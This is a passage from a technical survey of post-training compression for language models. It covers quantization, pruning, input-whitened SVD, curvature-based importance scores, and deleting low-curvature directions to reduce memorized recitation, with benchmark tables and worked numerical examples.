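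| Wanda | Diagonal of A | About d² operations | Some weights zero, the rest unchanged |
| AWQ | Average input magnitudes and a sample of inputs | One rounding of the layer per trial α | Low-precision weights and channel scales |

### Outlier activations

A few very large activations can make up most of A, because A averages squares. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work that found activations about 100 times the typical size in a few dimensions of models with more than about 6 billion parameters. If one of a layer's 4,096 inputs is 100 times as large as the others, its mean square is 10,000 times as large, and it accounts for 71% of the sum of A's diagonal entries.

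A few tokens can dominate in the same way. If an input equals 1,000 on one token in every thousand and 1 on the rest, the large values contribute 99.9% of its mean square, so A almost entirely reflects those rare tokens.

Protecting large activations is often right, since setting them to zero seriously damages a model. But large activations can also make it harder to compensate for errors in the weights on other inputs. GPTQ adds 1% of A's average diagonal value to every diagonal entry to keep the calculation stable. If 4,095 inputs have mean square 1 and one more input is 1,000 times as large, the added constant is 2.45, which is more than the mean square of an ordinary input. With this constant in the identical-input example, deleting w₁ would raise w₂ to only 1.29 instead of 2 and leave an error of about 0.50.

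Outliers are an even bigger problem when a method also rounds the activations. If one value in a token's vector is 100 and the others are near 1, a 4-bit grid covering the whole range has steps of about 6.7, so the others all round to zero. *A Unified Hessian-Guided Framework for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) derives separate terms for activation and weight rounding errors from a K-FAC-style estimate of the output KL divergence. It leaves out the product of the two errors, which contributes only higher-order terms.

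One remedy is to rotate the activations and apply the opposite rotation to the weights, which preserves the layer's function. If the rotation spreads a value of 100 evenly over 4,096 coordinates, each has a magnitude of about 1.6. The rotation does not change A's eigenvalues, so one direction still dominates. But that direction no longer lies along a single coordinate, so the rounding grid has a smaller range to cover.

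### How the methods compare now

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, compared all four methods on the same models with default settings. The table gives their results for LLaMA-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on two tests of mathematical reasoning. GSM8K contains school-level word problems and MATH-500 contains harder ones.

| Method | Compression | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
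|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 61.4% | 76.8% | 30.2% |
| AWQ | 4 bits per weight | 61.2% | 73.3% | 22.0% |
| GPTQ | 4 bits per weight | 61.4% | 71.6% | 19.8% |
| SparseGPT | Half the weights removed | 48.3% | 36.9% | 8.4% |
| Wanda | Half the weights removed | 40.6% | 19.5% | 7.6% |

Quantization did much better than pruning, even though it saved more memory. The pruned model needs an average of 9 bits per original weight, because it stores half the weights at 16 bits and uses one bit per position to record which ones remain. Quantization needs about 4. Both 4-bit methods kept almost all of the model's MMLU score but lost about a quarter to a third of its MATH-500 score.

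SparseGPT beat Wanda by 17 points on GSM8K here, a much larger margin than in the original LLaMA tests. This advantage disappeared on Qwen-2.5-7B, where Wanda scored 75.8% and SparseGPT 74.9%, compared with 86.7% for the unpruned model. How much it helps to use correlations between inputs therefore seems to depend heavily on the model.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) write in *G²PTQ* that GPTQ and its variants have become the standard choice for quantizing a model after training. They found that GPTQ still works well at 4 bits on a recent 125-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which averaged 77.6% on question-answering tests after GPTQ, compared with 78.3% before.

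### Why a small layerwise error can still do damage

Suppose a later layer uses only the difference y₁ − y₂ between two outputs. Errors of 0.1 in both outputs cancel, while errors of 0.1 and −0.1 change the difference by 0.2. The layerwise error, which is the sum of squared errors in the outputs, is 0.02 in both cases. The gradient covariance G would distinguish the two cases, because its off-diagonal entries are negative when the network uses a difference.

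Sun and colleagues found that language models pruned with Wanda consistently did better when the lowest-scoring weights were removed row by row rather than across the whole layer. They found this even though, for a given number of deletions, choosing across the whole layer minimizes the sum of squared scores, which is the diagonal estimate of the layerwise error. They did not find the same pattern in image classifiers.

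Errors from different layers also combine. GPTQ takes each layer's inputs from the partly compressed model and minimizes the difference between the outputs of the original and compressed weights on those inputs. It therefore does not correct errors already present in the inputs. A variant called GPTAQ adds a term for the accumulated error.

Other recent methods restore some of the gradient information. *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding* (2025) rounds one layer at a time but uses approximations to the Hessian of the whole model's KL divergence. *KronQ* (2026) uses a gradient factor together with A. GuidedQuant instead computes E[gᵢ²xxᵀ] for each output i and averages the results within groups of outputs. This accounts for whether large inputs and large gradients coincide, which K-FAC ignores, but leaves out interactions between outputs, which K-FAC includes.

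Liu and colleagues developed G²PTQ, which is designed to preserve the output of a whole transformer block, a group of layers that includes attention and a feed-forward network. For the last block, it uses the KL divergence between the original and compressed models' predictions. It also restores the first-order term that GPTQ drops. That term is zero before quantization, when the two models are identical, but not after some weights have changed. The table gives average accuracy on seven question-answering tests for LLaMA3-8B, which scored 69.8% before quantization. The table uses the more accurate version of G²PTQ, which updates its estimates several times within each block.

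| Method | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round to nearest | 66.0% | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| GPTQ | 68.4% | 64.6% | 38.6% |
| GPTAQ | 68.7% | 65.7% | 42.4% |
| GuidedQuant | 68.8% | 66.0% | 43.2% |
| G²PTQ | 69.4% | 66.6% | 51.2% |

At 4 bits, preserving each layer's output is nearly enough, and the best method is only one point ahead of GPTQ. At 2 bits the gap is almost 13 points. In a test on Qwen3-0.6B at 3 bits, most of the improvement came from switching from single layers to whole blocks, which raised accuracy from 33.1% to 37.4%. All the other changes together raised it further to 39.8%.

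Gradient information does not always help. On Qwen3.5-2B, GuidedQuant had a slightly higher KL divergence from the original model than GPTQ at all three precisions. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the weakness of methods like GuidedQuant to computing the Fisher estimate once, before any weights change, so it becomes less accurate as quantization proceeds. G²PTQ updates its estimates as it goes, but it needed 2.24 hours and 12.5 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.43 hours and 4.6 GB for GPTQ. The extra time and memory are hard to justify for one point of accuracy at 4 bits but may be worthwhile at 2 bits.

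## Singular value decomposition weighted by the inputs

Low-rank compression replaces a layer's weight matrix W with the product of two thinner matrices, whereas pruning and quantization keep W and simplify its entries. If W has m rows and n columns, and the thin matrices share an inner dimension k, they contain k(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces the count only if k is below 2,048, and a 20% reduction requires k = 1,638. But the compressed layer consists of two ordinary matrix multiplications, so it needs no special hardware to run faster.

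Many matrices W′ have rank k. The activation covariance A determines which of them best preserves the layer's output on average.

### The Eckart–Young theorem

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of components:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Component i measures how far the input extends in the direction vᵢ, multiplies that by the singular value σᵢ, and adds the result to the output in the direction uᵢ. The vᵢ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the uᵢ. The singular values are never negative and run from largest to smallest. Keeping only the first k components gives a matrix of rank k, written W_k.

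By the Eckart–Young theorem, W_k minimizes ‖W − W′‖_F², the sum of squared differences between entries, over all matrices W′ of rank k. The minimum is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values.

To see why, note that the outputs of a rank-k matrix lie in a k-dimensional space. If P is the projection onto that space, the closest matrix to W with outputs there is PW, at a distance of ‖W‖_F² − ‖PW‖_F². The last term is

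‖PW‖_F² = Σ σᵢ² (uᵢᵀPuᵢ),

where the factors in brackets lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most k. The sum is largest when the k largest singular values have a factor of 1, which means projecting onto u₁ to u_k. That projection turns W into W_k.

### Whitening the inputs

Staying close to the entries of W is the right goal only if the inputs have the same mean square in every direction. Otherwise the error to minimize is the layerwise error from the previous section, tr(DADᵀ), where D = W − W′. Take any matrix S with SSᵀ = A. Then

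E‖(W − W′)x‖² = tr(DSSᵀDᵀ) = ‖DS‖_F² = ‖WS − W′S‖_F².

If S has an inverse, W′S has the same rank as W′, and every rank-k matrix B equals W′S for exactly one W′, namely BS⁻¹. Finding the best W′ therefore means finding the rank-k matrix closest to WS. By the Eckart–Young theorem that is (WS)_k, so the best replacement is

W′ = (WS)_k S⁻¹,

and its expected error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values of WS. This is called whitening because the transformed input S⁻¹x has the identity matrix as its covariance.

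Suppose W = diag(3, 1), so that y₁ = 3x₁ and y₂ = x₂, and the two inputs are uncorrelated with mean squares of 0.01 and 4. Plain truncation to rank 1 keeps the first component, because 3 is larger than 1, and loses x₂, so its expected squared error is 1² × 4 = 4. Whitened truncation uses S = diag(0.1, 2), which gives WS = diag(0.3, 2). It keeps the second component, because 2 is larger than 0.3, and its expected squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. The output's total mean square is 4.09, of which plain truncation loses 98% and whitened truncation loses 2%.

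### Cholesky factors and nearly singular covariances

Any S with SSᵀ = A gives the same W′, because two such matrices differ only by a rotation or reflection. Most methods use the Cholesky factor, which is zero above its diagonal and quick to compute and invert. If A is a 2 × 2 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it, the rows of S are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.44).

S has no inverse if the calibration inputs never vary in some direction, as when two inputs are always identical. The usual remedy, as in GPTQ, is to add a small constant λ, called a ridge, to the diagonal of A. This changes the error being minimized to

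E‖Dx‖² + λ‖D‖_F²,

which adds a small penalty for changing W even in directions that the calibration sample never used. *CoSpaDi* (2025) accordingly describes whitening as exact when A is positive definite and as a stabilized approximation otherwise.

W′ can be computed without inverting S. If U_k is the matrix with columns u₁ to u_k from the decomposition of WS, then (WS)_k = U_kU_kᵀWS, and multiplying on the right by S⁻¹ gives W′ = U_kU_kᵀW. The columns of U_k are the top k eigenvectors of WAWᵀ, which exist whether or not A has an inverse. *COALA* (2025) develops an inversion-free method for nearly singular covariances. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *SLORR* (2026) replaced the ridge with a formula that allows singular covariances and found no notable improvement in the compressed models.

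### SVD-LLM

*SVD-LLM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced Cholesky whitening for compressing large language models and proved the link between dropped singular values and output error. According to *AA-SVD* (Sinha and Fleuret, 2026), a 2021 method called DRONE had already minimized the same error. Two other methods for language models, FWSVD and ASVD, used the data more crudely. FWSVD weighted W by Fisher information, and ASVD multiplied each column of W by the average magnitude of its input, which ignores correlations between inputs. With ASVD's scaling, dropping the smallest singular value does not always cause the least error. In one example from *SVD-LLM*, dropping a singular value of 0.1 caused an error of 1.1, while dropping one of 0.9 caused an error of 0.7.

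Wang and colleagues computed A from 256 samples of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and removed 20% of the weights of LLaMA-7B. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 5.68 to 20,061 with plain SVD, 1,727 with FWSVD, 11.14 with ASVD and 7.94 with SVD-LLM. On C4, a collection of web text, perplexity was almost the same with ASVD (15.93) and SVD-LLM (15.84). At this ratio, SVD-LLM therefore outperformed ASVD mainly on text like the calibration sample.

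With 40% of the weights removed, SVD-LLM had far lower perplexity than ASVD on both, at 13.11 and 49.83 compared with 1,407 and 1,109. Some of that difference may come from an extra step that SVD-LLM applies only at 40% and above, which refits one of the two thin matrices to the inputs that the compressed model produces.

### Dividing the rank among matrices

The whitening theorem determines which components to keep within a matrix, but not how many to keep in each one. SVD-LLM compresses every matrix by the same ratio. *SVD-LLM V2* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2025) instead sets a separate ratio for each matrix based on its theoretical truncation error.

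In *Zero Sum SVD*, Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2026) tried pooling the singular values of all the whitened matrices in LLaMA-7B and dropping the smallest. With 40% of the weights removed, perplexity was 32,750. It was probably this high because the singular values of WS depend on the scale of a layer's outputs, which is a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depend on those outputs.

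Their own method estimates the effect of each component on the loss. If M is the gradient of the calibration loss with respect to W, removing component i changes the loss by about

−σᵢuᵢᵀM(S⁻¹)ᵀvᵢ.

This is a first-order estimate, so it can be negative. The method still removes each matrix's smallest components first, but it chooses between matrices so that the predicted changes in loss add up to roughly zero. This gave a perplexity of 11.4. Ignoring the sign and removing the components with the smallest predicted effect worked almost as well, at 12.0, as did a version based on diagonal Fisher information. Removing the components with the most negative predictions should have lowered the loss, but it raised perplexity to 369,350. A linear estimate is evidently not reliable enough for so many deletions whose predicted effects have the same sign.

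*LACE-SVD* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss directly. It compresses one layer at a time at several ratios, records the increase in calibration loss, and searches for the combination of ratios with the smallest total increase. This avoids the linear approximation but still assumes that the increases from different layers add up. In LLaMA-7B, the search kept more of the first and last layers than of the middle ones.

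### Inputs changed by earlier compression

Compressing one layer changes the inputs to every later layer. *Understanding Calibration and Truncation Error Propagation in Training-Free Low-Rank Compression for LLMs* (Odema, De Micheli and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Llama-3.2-3B using a related method, UniQL. The squared error in the activations, relative to their squared size, grew from about 0.01 at layer 5 to 0.27 at the last layer. A covariance computed from the original model therefore becomes less accurate with depth.

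Sinha and Fleuret derive a correction. Let x be a layer's original input and x̃ the input it receives after compression of the earlier layers. To minimize E‖Wx − W′x̃‖², one first finds the matrix that best predicts the original output from the new input,

W E[xx̃ᵀ] E[x̃x̃ᵀ]⁻¹,

and then whitens and truncates that matrix using the covariance of x̃. The calculation still needs only averages of products. As a separate step, they train all the thin matrices in a transformer block together to restore the block's output.

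Training mattered much more than the correction. With 20% of LLaMA-7B's weights removed and no training, the corrected version had a perplexity of 7.68, compared with 7.89 for ordinary whitening. With training, ordinary whitening did better, at 6.89 compared with 7.08, so Sinha and Fleuret use it in their final method. Training also lowered the perplexity of plain SVD from about 20,000 to 7.35, which is better than ordinary whitening without training but worse than ordinary whitening with it.

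Repairing the compressed model without training also helps when compression is severe. *SVD-Surgeon* (Safari and Hutter, 2026) applies the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula to singular values, adjusting the ones that remain to compensate for those removed. It uses an empirical Fisher matrix with one row and column per singular value. Adding this method to SVD-LLM on OPT-6.7B lowered perplexity from 53.23 to 23.76 with 60% of the weights removed, but only from 12.05 to 12.00 with 20% removed.

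The table compares perplexities for LLaMA-7B at three levels of compression. All the methods used WikiText-2 for calibration. The uncompressed model scores 5.68 on WikiText-2 and 7.34 on C4.

| Method | WikiText-2, 20% removed | 40% | 60% | C4, 20% removed | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-LLM | 7.94 | 13.11 | 53.74 | 15.84 | 49.83 | 345.49 |
| LACE-SVD | 7.39 | 12.00 | 32.57 | 10.99 | 21.30 | 72.15 |
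| Zero Sum SVD | 6.74 | 11.44 | 45.17 | 10.74 | 34.13 | 212.57 |
| AA-SVD | 6.89 | 8.35 | 13.67 | 12.04 | 18.97 | 46.14 |

The 60% figures for SVD-LLM are those quoted in later papers; the original paper reported 42.30 and 246.89. The Zero Sum SVD results don't include its optional gradient correction. Five rounds of correction lower its WikiText-2 perplexity at 60% to 20.41. AA-SVD performs much better than the other methods at 40% and 60%, where the errors it reduces through training are largest. Zero Sum SVD is best on both datasets at 20%. Every method does relatively worse on C4 than on WikiText-2.

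### Weighting the outputs as well

Whitening by A treats all errors in a layer's output as equally harmful. Tang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *GA-SVD*, add the gradient covariance G, as K-FAC does. If G = RRᵀ, the estimated cost is

tr(GDADᵀ) = ‖RᵀDS‖_F²,

so the same proof applies to RᵀWS. They compute both covariances on text that a first compressed version of the model generates, using the gradient of the KL divergence between its predictions and the original model's. This way, the averages reflect the inputs the compressed model creates for itself when it writes. They then search for good ranks by making random changes and keeping the best result.

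The language model Qwen3-32B scored 89.0% on the GSM8K word problems before compression. It scored 63.1% after GA-SVD removed 20% of its weights and 31.2% after SVD-LLM removed the same share. Its average on four multiple-choice tests fell from 75.6% to 63.1% with GA-SVD and 62.8% with SVD-LLM. Multiple-choice tests can therefore miss much of the damage to a model's ability to write out a solution.

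The gradient covariance may explain only a small part of the improvement. On another model, Mistral-7B, GA-SVD solved 20.7% of the HumanEval programming problems. It solved 19.1% without gradient whitening, a difference of about three problems out of 164, and 16.7% without the rank search. When it used gradients of the ordinary language modelling loss, it solved 18.9%, no better than without gradient whitening.

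Even the better of these results is poor for a saving of 20%. In the tests described earlier, 4-bit quantization saved about 75% of the memory and left LLaMA-3.1-8B with more than 90% of its original GSM8K score.

### Does one covariance fit every prompt?

All these methods use averages over a calibration set to choose a fixed set of components. In the two-input example, x₁ has a mean square of 0.01. Suppose it has a mean square of 1 in one prompt out of 100 and is zero in the others. Whitening drops the first component because that gives the smaller error on average, but on that one prompt it gives an error of 9, while dropping the second would give 4.

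Zhu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Different Prompts, Different Ranks*, found signs of this in LLaMA-7B. They divided WikiText-2 into windows of 2,048 tokens and compared the compressed and original models on each. Perplexity rose by a similar amount in most windows but jumped in a few where the original model had no particular difficulty. They also measured how sensitive the loss was to each component across datasets. The top components mattered on all of them, but the importance of the lower ones depended heavily on the dataset. The loss on WikiText-2 was sensitive mostly to the top components, while the loss on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, was sensitive to a more scattered selection.

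PARSE leaves the whitened components unchanged but trains a small linear router for each matrix to choose which of them to use for each prompt. Applied to SVD-LLM at 20% compression, it raised average accuracy on seven tests from 44% to 48%. At 60% compression, it lowered perplexity on WikiText-2 from 53.74 to 27.18. Similar prompts tended to use similar components, and the selection changed little as the model generated its answer.

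Zhu and colleagues also trained a router on WikiText-2 alone, starting from a different compression method, and perplexity still improved on all three datasets they tested. This suggests that the gains of the router trained on C4 may not come just from better data. A more serious limitation is that PARSE has to keep in memory any component that some prompt might need, so it is not a like-for-like replacement for a model that has deleted those components.

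The findings are good evidence against using one fixed ranking for every prompt, especially for components near the cutoff. They do not show that each prompt needs its own whitening matrix, because PARSE never recomputes S.

### What a component means

Since WAWᵀ is the uncentred covariance of the layer's output, E[yyᵀ], whitened SVD is equivalent to principal component analysis of the output without subtracting the mean. Component i contributes σᵢ² to the output's mean squared norm (its total variance if the mean is zero), so ordering the components by singular value also orders them by this contribution.

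Component i is active by the amount vᵢᵀS⁻¹x, and the product of any two different components' activities averages to zero. This follows from the algebra whatever the layer computes, so it is not evidence that each component is a separate mechanism. The directions vᵢ are perpendicular only in the whitened coordinates. In terms of the original input, component i responds to the direction (S⁻¹)ᵀvᵢ, and as Safari and Hutter note, these directions are generally not orthonormal. If two singular values are equal, the choice of components is partly arbitrary.

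Suppose a layer has two mechanisms. One produces the output (1, 0) on half the tokens, and the other produces (0.8, 0.6) on the rest. The first component points along (0.95, 0.32), between the two outputs, and accounts for 90% of the mean squared output. Keeping only that component gives (0.9, 0.3) on every token. This has the lowest mean squared error of any rank-1 replacement, but the rest of the network no longer receives any information from the layer about which mechanism was active. That information was all in the second component, which accounts for only 10% of the mean squared output.

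Singular directions sometimes match recognizable functions. *Beyond Components* (2025) reports that different singular directions within a single attention head perform separate functions, such as marking important entities and responding to the start of a sequence. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) found that singular vectors aligned closely with features in a model whose features they could observe directly, and showed theoretically that this alignment should occur under a range of conditions. Neither result follows from the whitening theorem, which concerns only output error. For models whose features can't be observed directly, Franco and colleagues propose testing whether a few singular vectors account for most of the attention between two tokens, as they should if singular vectors align with features.

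## Rarely used weights and averaged importance

A router like PARSE can restore a component for a prompt that needs it, as long as the component is still in memory. Most compression methods rank weights or components by an average over tokens and permanently discard the lowest-ranked ones. This average gives a low score to those the model rarely uses, even if they matter a lot when it does use them.

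### Frequency times sensitivity

Suppose a mechanism, meaning a weight or a group of weights that does one job, affects the output on a fraction p of tokens. Let s be its average squared gradient on those tokens. On all the others its squared gradient is zero, so the average over all tokens is

p·s + (1 − p)·0 = ps.

A mechanism used on every token with s = 1 scores 1. One used on a single token in a million scores only 0.001 with s = 1,000, even though it is a thousand times as sensitive when in use. To score 1, it would need s = 1,000,000, which means gradients 1,000 times as large as the common mechanism's.

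This ranking is right for minimizing average damage. If the damage from separate deletions adds up, deleting a thousand of these rare mechanisms does as much average damage as deleting the common one. But the damage from deleting the rare mechanisms is concentrated on at most one token in a thousand, where it is severe.

K-FAC averages inputs and gradients separately, so it can multiply a mechanism's importance by its frequency twice. If a mechanism is active a fraction p of the time and has importance s when active, its average importance is ps. But if the mechanism has its own input direction and gradient direction, K-FAC gives it a score of p²s, which is a million times too low when p is one in a million.

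Frequency also appears in the curvature of a language model's last layer. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, derive it for a linear model with one row of weights per output token. On a single input x, the curvature for token k's row is q(1 − q)xxᵀ, where q is the probability the model gives to token k. Suppose q is substantial when k is the correct token and close to chance otherwise. Averaging over the data then gives approximately

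πₖ q(1 − q) E[xxᵀ | k is correct],

where πₖ is the frequency of token k. If the model predicts two tokens equally well from similar inputs, their curvatures differ by the ratio of their frequencies. In ordinary text the 100th most common word is roughly a hundredth as frequent as the most common one, so its row has about a hundredth of the curvature. The formula does not cover the very rarest tokens, for which the neglected terms matter. It also fails at the start of training, when the model gives every token the same probability and all the rows have equal curvature.

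A similar product determines what a network of limited size learns. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture of regression tasks and proved that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the largest product of task frequency and variance within the task. They also trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on text that contained new tasks at controlled frequencies, and only the larger models learned the rare and complex ones. Much of a large model's advantage over a small one may therefore be its skill at rare tasks, and an averaged importance score ranks the weights that support this skill near the bottom.

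### Missing from the sample

A small calibration set creates a separate problem. Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Matters*, use a common size, 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 262,144 tokens in all. If tokens were independent, the probability that a one-in-a-million event never occurs in such a sample would be

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^262,144 ≈ 0.77.

The mechanism's measured score is then exactly zero. If the event occurs once, its measured frequency is 3.8 times too high, but with s = 1,000 the score is still only 0.0038.

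Tokens in real text are not independent, so the sample is more likely to contain no uses of the mechanism. A rare topic tends to come up several times in one document and not at all in the next thousand. If the mechanism is always used on ten tokens of the same passage, the sample contains 0.026 such passages on average, and the probability that it contains none rises to 97%.

A larger sample is less likely to miss the rare mechanism entirely. The probability of missing it falls to 5% with 3 million independent tokens, and 20 million would contain about 20 occurrences on average. But the measured score then settles at its true value of 0.001, still a thousand times lower than that of the common mechanism. Only a change in the mix of text, such as a calibration set chosen to cover rare topics, would raise p itself. Similarly, Kunstner and colleagues found that gradient descent made slow progress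 on rare classes during training even when every step used the whole dataset, so that no class could be missing.

### Deleting the flattest directions

Merullo and colleagues tested what a language model stores in the directions with the lowest average curvature. They wanted to stop the model from reproducing training text word for word. They used 20 million tokens, which was more than enough to rule out most sampling problems, so the experiment mainly tests the effects of averaging.

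They computed A and G for the feed-forward layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training data is public, with labels drawn from the model. Let uᵢ and λᵢ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of G, and vⱼ and μⱼ those of A. Any weight matrix W can then be written as

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

The estimated curvature for each pair (i, j) is λᵢμⱼ. Merullo and colleagues sorted the pairs by this product, kept the largest until their products added up to 60% of the total, and set the other coefficients Cᵢⱼ to zero. For example, if G has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and A has eigenvalues 3 and 1, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first is 60% of the total, so the rule sets the other three coefficients to zero.

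Like pruning by Fᵢᵢ alone, the rule ignores the size of the components it deletes. Under the K-FAC approximation, removing a component with coefficient Cᵢⱼ changes the output distribution by ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ², but the ranking leaves out Cᵢⱼ.

The rule was applied to two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25. The test used passages that the original model recited almost perfectly. Some came from its pretraining data, with 64 tokens as the prompt and the next 48 as the target. The others were historical quotations that had not been used to tune the edit, and the model had to complete their last 8 tokens.

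The table compares the edit with plain SVD and with BalancedSubnet, which learns from a list of memorized passages which individual weights to delete.

| Model and edit | Exact recitation, pretraining text | Exact recitation, quotations | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 7B, plain SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
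| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| 1B, plain SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |

The K-FAC edit was far better than BalancedSubnet at suppressing held-out quotations. Its ranking of the directions required no memorized passages, although Merullo and colleagues used some to choose which layers to edit.

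Plain SVD did about as well as K-FAC on the 7B model, with slightly less recitation of pretraining text and slightly lower perplexity, so most of the effect there evidently does not require measuring curvature. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the largest singular directions of W may line up with the main directions of A, but they did not test this. The case for K-FAC is stronger on the 1B model's quotations and on an image classifier trained with 10% random labels. Each edit cut the classifier's recall of the random labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. The classifier then gave the true label for 66.5% of those images after the K-FAC edit and 58.9% after the SVD edit. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with K-FAC and to 67.8% with SVD.

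The K-FAC edit affected other abilities unevenly. The 7B model's scores were 95–106% of their original values on tests of logical reasoning and 93–99% on open-book questions, where the prompt contains the answer. They fell to 74–86% on closed-book questions, which the model has to answer from memory, and to 66–74% on mathematics. The K-FAC edit lowered the score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, from 67.5% to 44.7%, while BalancedSubnet lowered it only to 61.0% despite raising perplexity slightly more. The rise in perplexity therefore doesn't fully explain the K-FAC edit's effect on mathematics.

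Among factual questions, accuracy fell most on the less frequent relations. It changed by a few points at most on relations such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, but fell by 78% of its original value on company chief executives. The frequency ranking is approximate because it comes from how an earlier OLMo model represented each relation rather than from a direct count.

### Sharp for one example, flat on average

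Deleting directions whose curvature is low when averaged over many examples removes memorization. This is consistent with earlier work that linked memorization to high curvature, because that work measured curvature one example at a time.

Suppose a model has memorized 10,000 passages, each through its own direction in weight space. The loss on each passage has curvature 100 along that passage's own direction, 1 along a direction that all the passages share, and 0 along the other passages' directions. Averaged over all the passages, the curvature along each passage's own direction is only 100/10,000 = 0.01, while the curvature along the shared direction is still 1, so the average reverses the order that holds for any single passage.

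Averaging dilutes the private directions. Merullo and colleagues write that they "largely cancel in the average", but squared gradients are never negative, so they cannot cancel. In the example, the private directions still have a total curvature of 100, but it is spread over 10,000 directions, so a method that ranks directions separately deletes all of them before it deletes the shared one.

The evidence that memorized examples are individually sharp comes largely from measuring how the loss curves as the input changes, rather than as the weights change. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) gave 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and averaged each image's input curvature over all of training. A mislabelled image had higher curvature than a correctly labelled one 97.4% of the time. In the original datasets,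 the images with the highest curvature included both mislabelled images and unusual but correctly labelled ones.

The curvature of the loss with respect to a layer's input and its curvature with respect to the layer's weights both depend on H_y, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output y = Wx. With the rest of the network held fixed, the input curvature is WᵀH_yW and the weight curvature is H_y ⊗ xxᵀ. Both grow with H_y, but they are not interchangeable, and either can be small at the end of training. As with the confident one-weight classifier, near-certain predictions make a memorized passage's contribution to F small even before averaging.

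Input curvature is also better at indicating how much a whole model has memorized than whether it has memorized a particular example, at least in image generators. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the average input curvature over training images rose as a model began to reproduce them, but the curvature of a particular image did not predict how often the model copied it.

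Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested the averaging argument more directly in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, using the exact Fisher matrix of each layer. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR-10 and trained a small image classifier until it had learned all the images, including the noise. Keeping only about the top 45 Fisher directions of the first layer left accuracy on real images close to its maximum, while accuracy on the noise images fell from 100% to below 30%. The separation therefore does not depend on K-FAC's extra penalty for rarity. In the last layer, however, the two accuracies rose and fell together, so no cut-off separated them.

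They also measured which examples contributed to each direction. Real images dominated the top directions and noise images dominated the bottom ones, as expected from the dilution argument. But when they trained another network with 10% of the real images mislabelled, the mislabelled and correctly labelled images contributed in the same proportion across all directions. A mislabelled photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so it may well use many of the same directions as correctly labelled images.

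For the mislabelled images, the result depended heavily on the data used to compute the Fisher matrix. Using only correctly labelled images gave a clear separation across the whole network, but using a sample of the full training set, including the wrong labels, gave almost none. Some individual layers still showed the separation in that case. This is a practical problem because anyone who could pick out the correctly labelled images in advance would already know much of what the method is supposed to reveal.

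### Memorization, rare use or delicate calculation?

Low average curvature has at least three possible explanations: the direction may hold memorized text, serve a general skill used on few tokens, or make a small but necessary correction on many tokens. The score does not distinguish the last two because it depends only on the product ps.

The recitation results are consistent with memorization, but recitation is easy to disrupt. If an edit left each token with a 93% chance of being right, independently of the others, only about 3% of 48-token passages would survive intact. Edits unrelated to curvature also reduce recitation. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports a large fall after removing attention heads that were not needed for a language benchmark. Removing heads at random also reduced recitation, but it raised the perplexity of one model, GPT-2-XL, from 10 to 147. A fall in recitation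 alone is therefore weak evidence about what the deleted directions did, and how much of the model's other abilities survived is more informative.

Rare use better explains the pattern among facts. A model needs the name of the person who runs a particular company far less often than the name of the largest city in France, and the rarer relations lost more. This is still a correlation across 26 relations, with an indirect measure of frequency.

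Mathematics is the hardest case to interpret. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original and reached the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave 220 instead of 260. The edit may have removed a stored fact about addition or disturbed a calculation that has to be exact. Merullo and colleagues found that activations on arithmetic problems relied more on the flat directions than activations on ordinary text did, which fits both explanations. They acknowledge that they have to speculate. Recording how many tokens each deleted component affected, and by how much, could reveal more.

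Scoring explains only a little of why reasoning held up so well. Guessing earns points on a multiple-choice test but almost none on GSM8K, yet the edited model still kept 94% of its margin over guessing on Winogrande, a two-choice test of common sense. It kept 98% of its raw score on Winogrande and 66% on GSM8K.

A flat direction can also mix useful and useless content. Bernstein and colleagues analysed a linear model that predicts noisy labels from some informative inputs and d random ones of variance 1, which serve only to memorize the noise. With n training examples and r informative inputs, an informative input stands apart from the random ones only if its variance exceeds

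1 + √(d/(n − r)).

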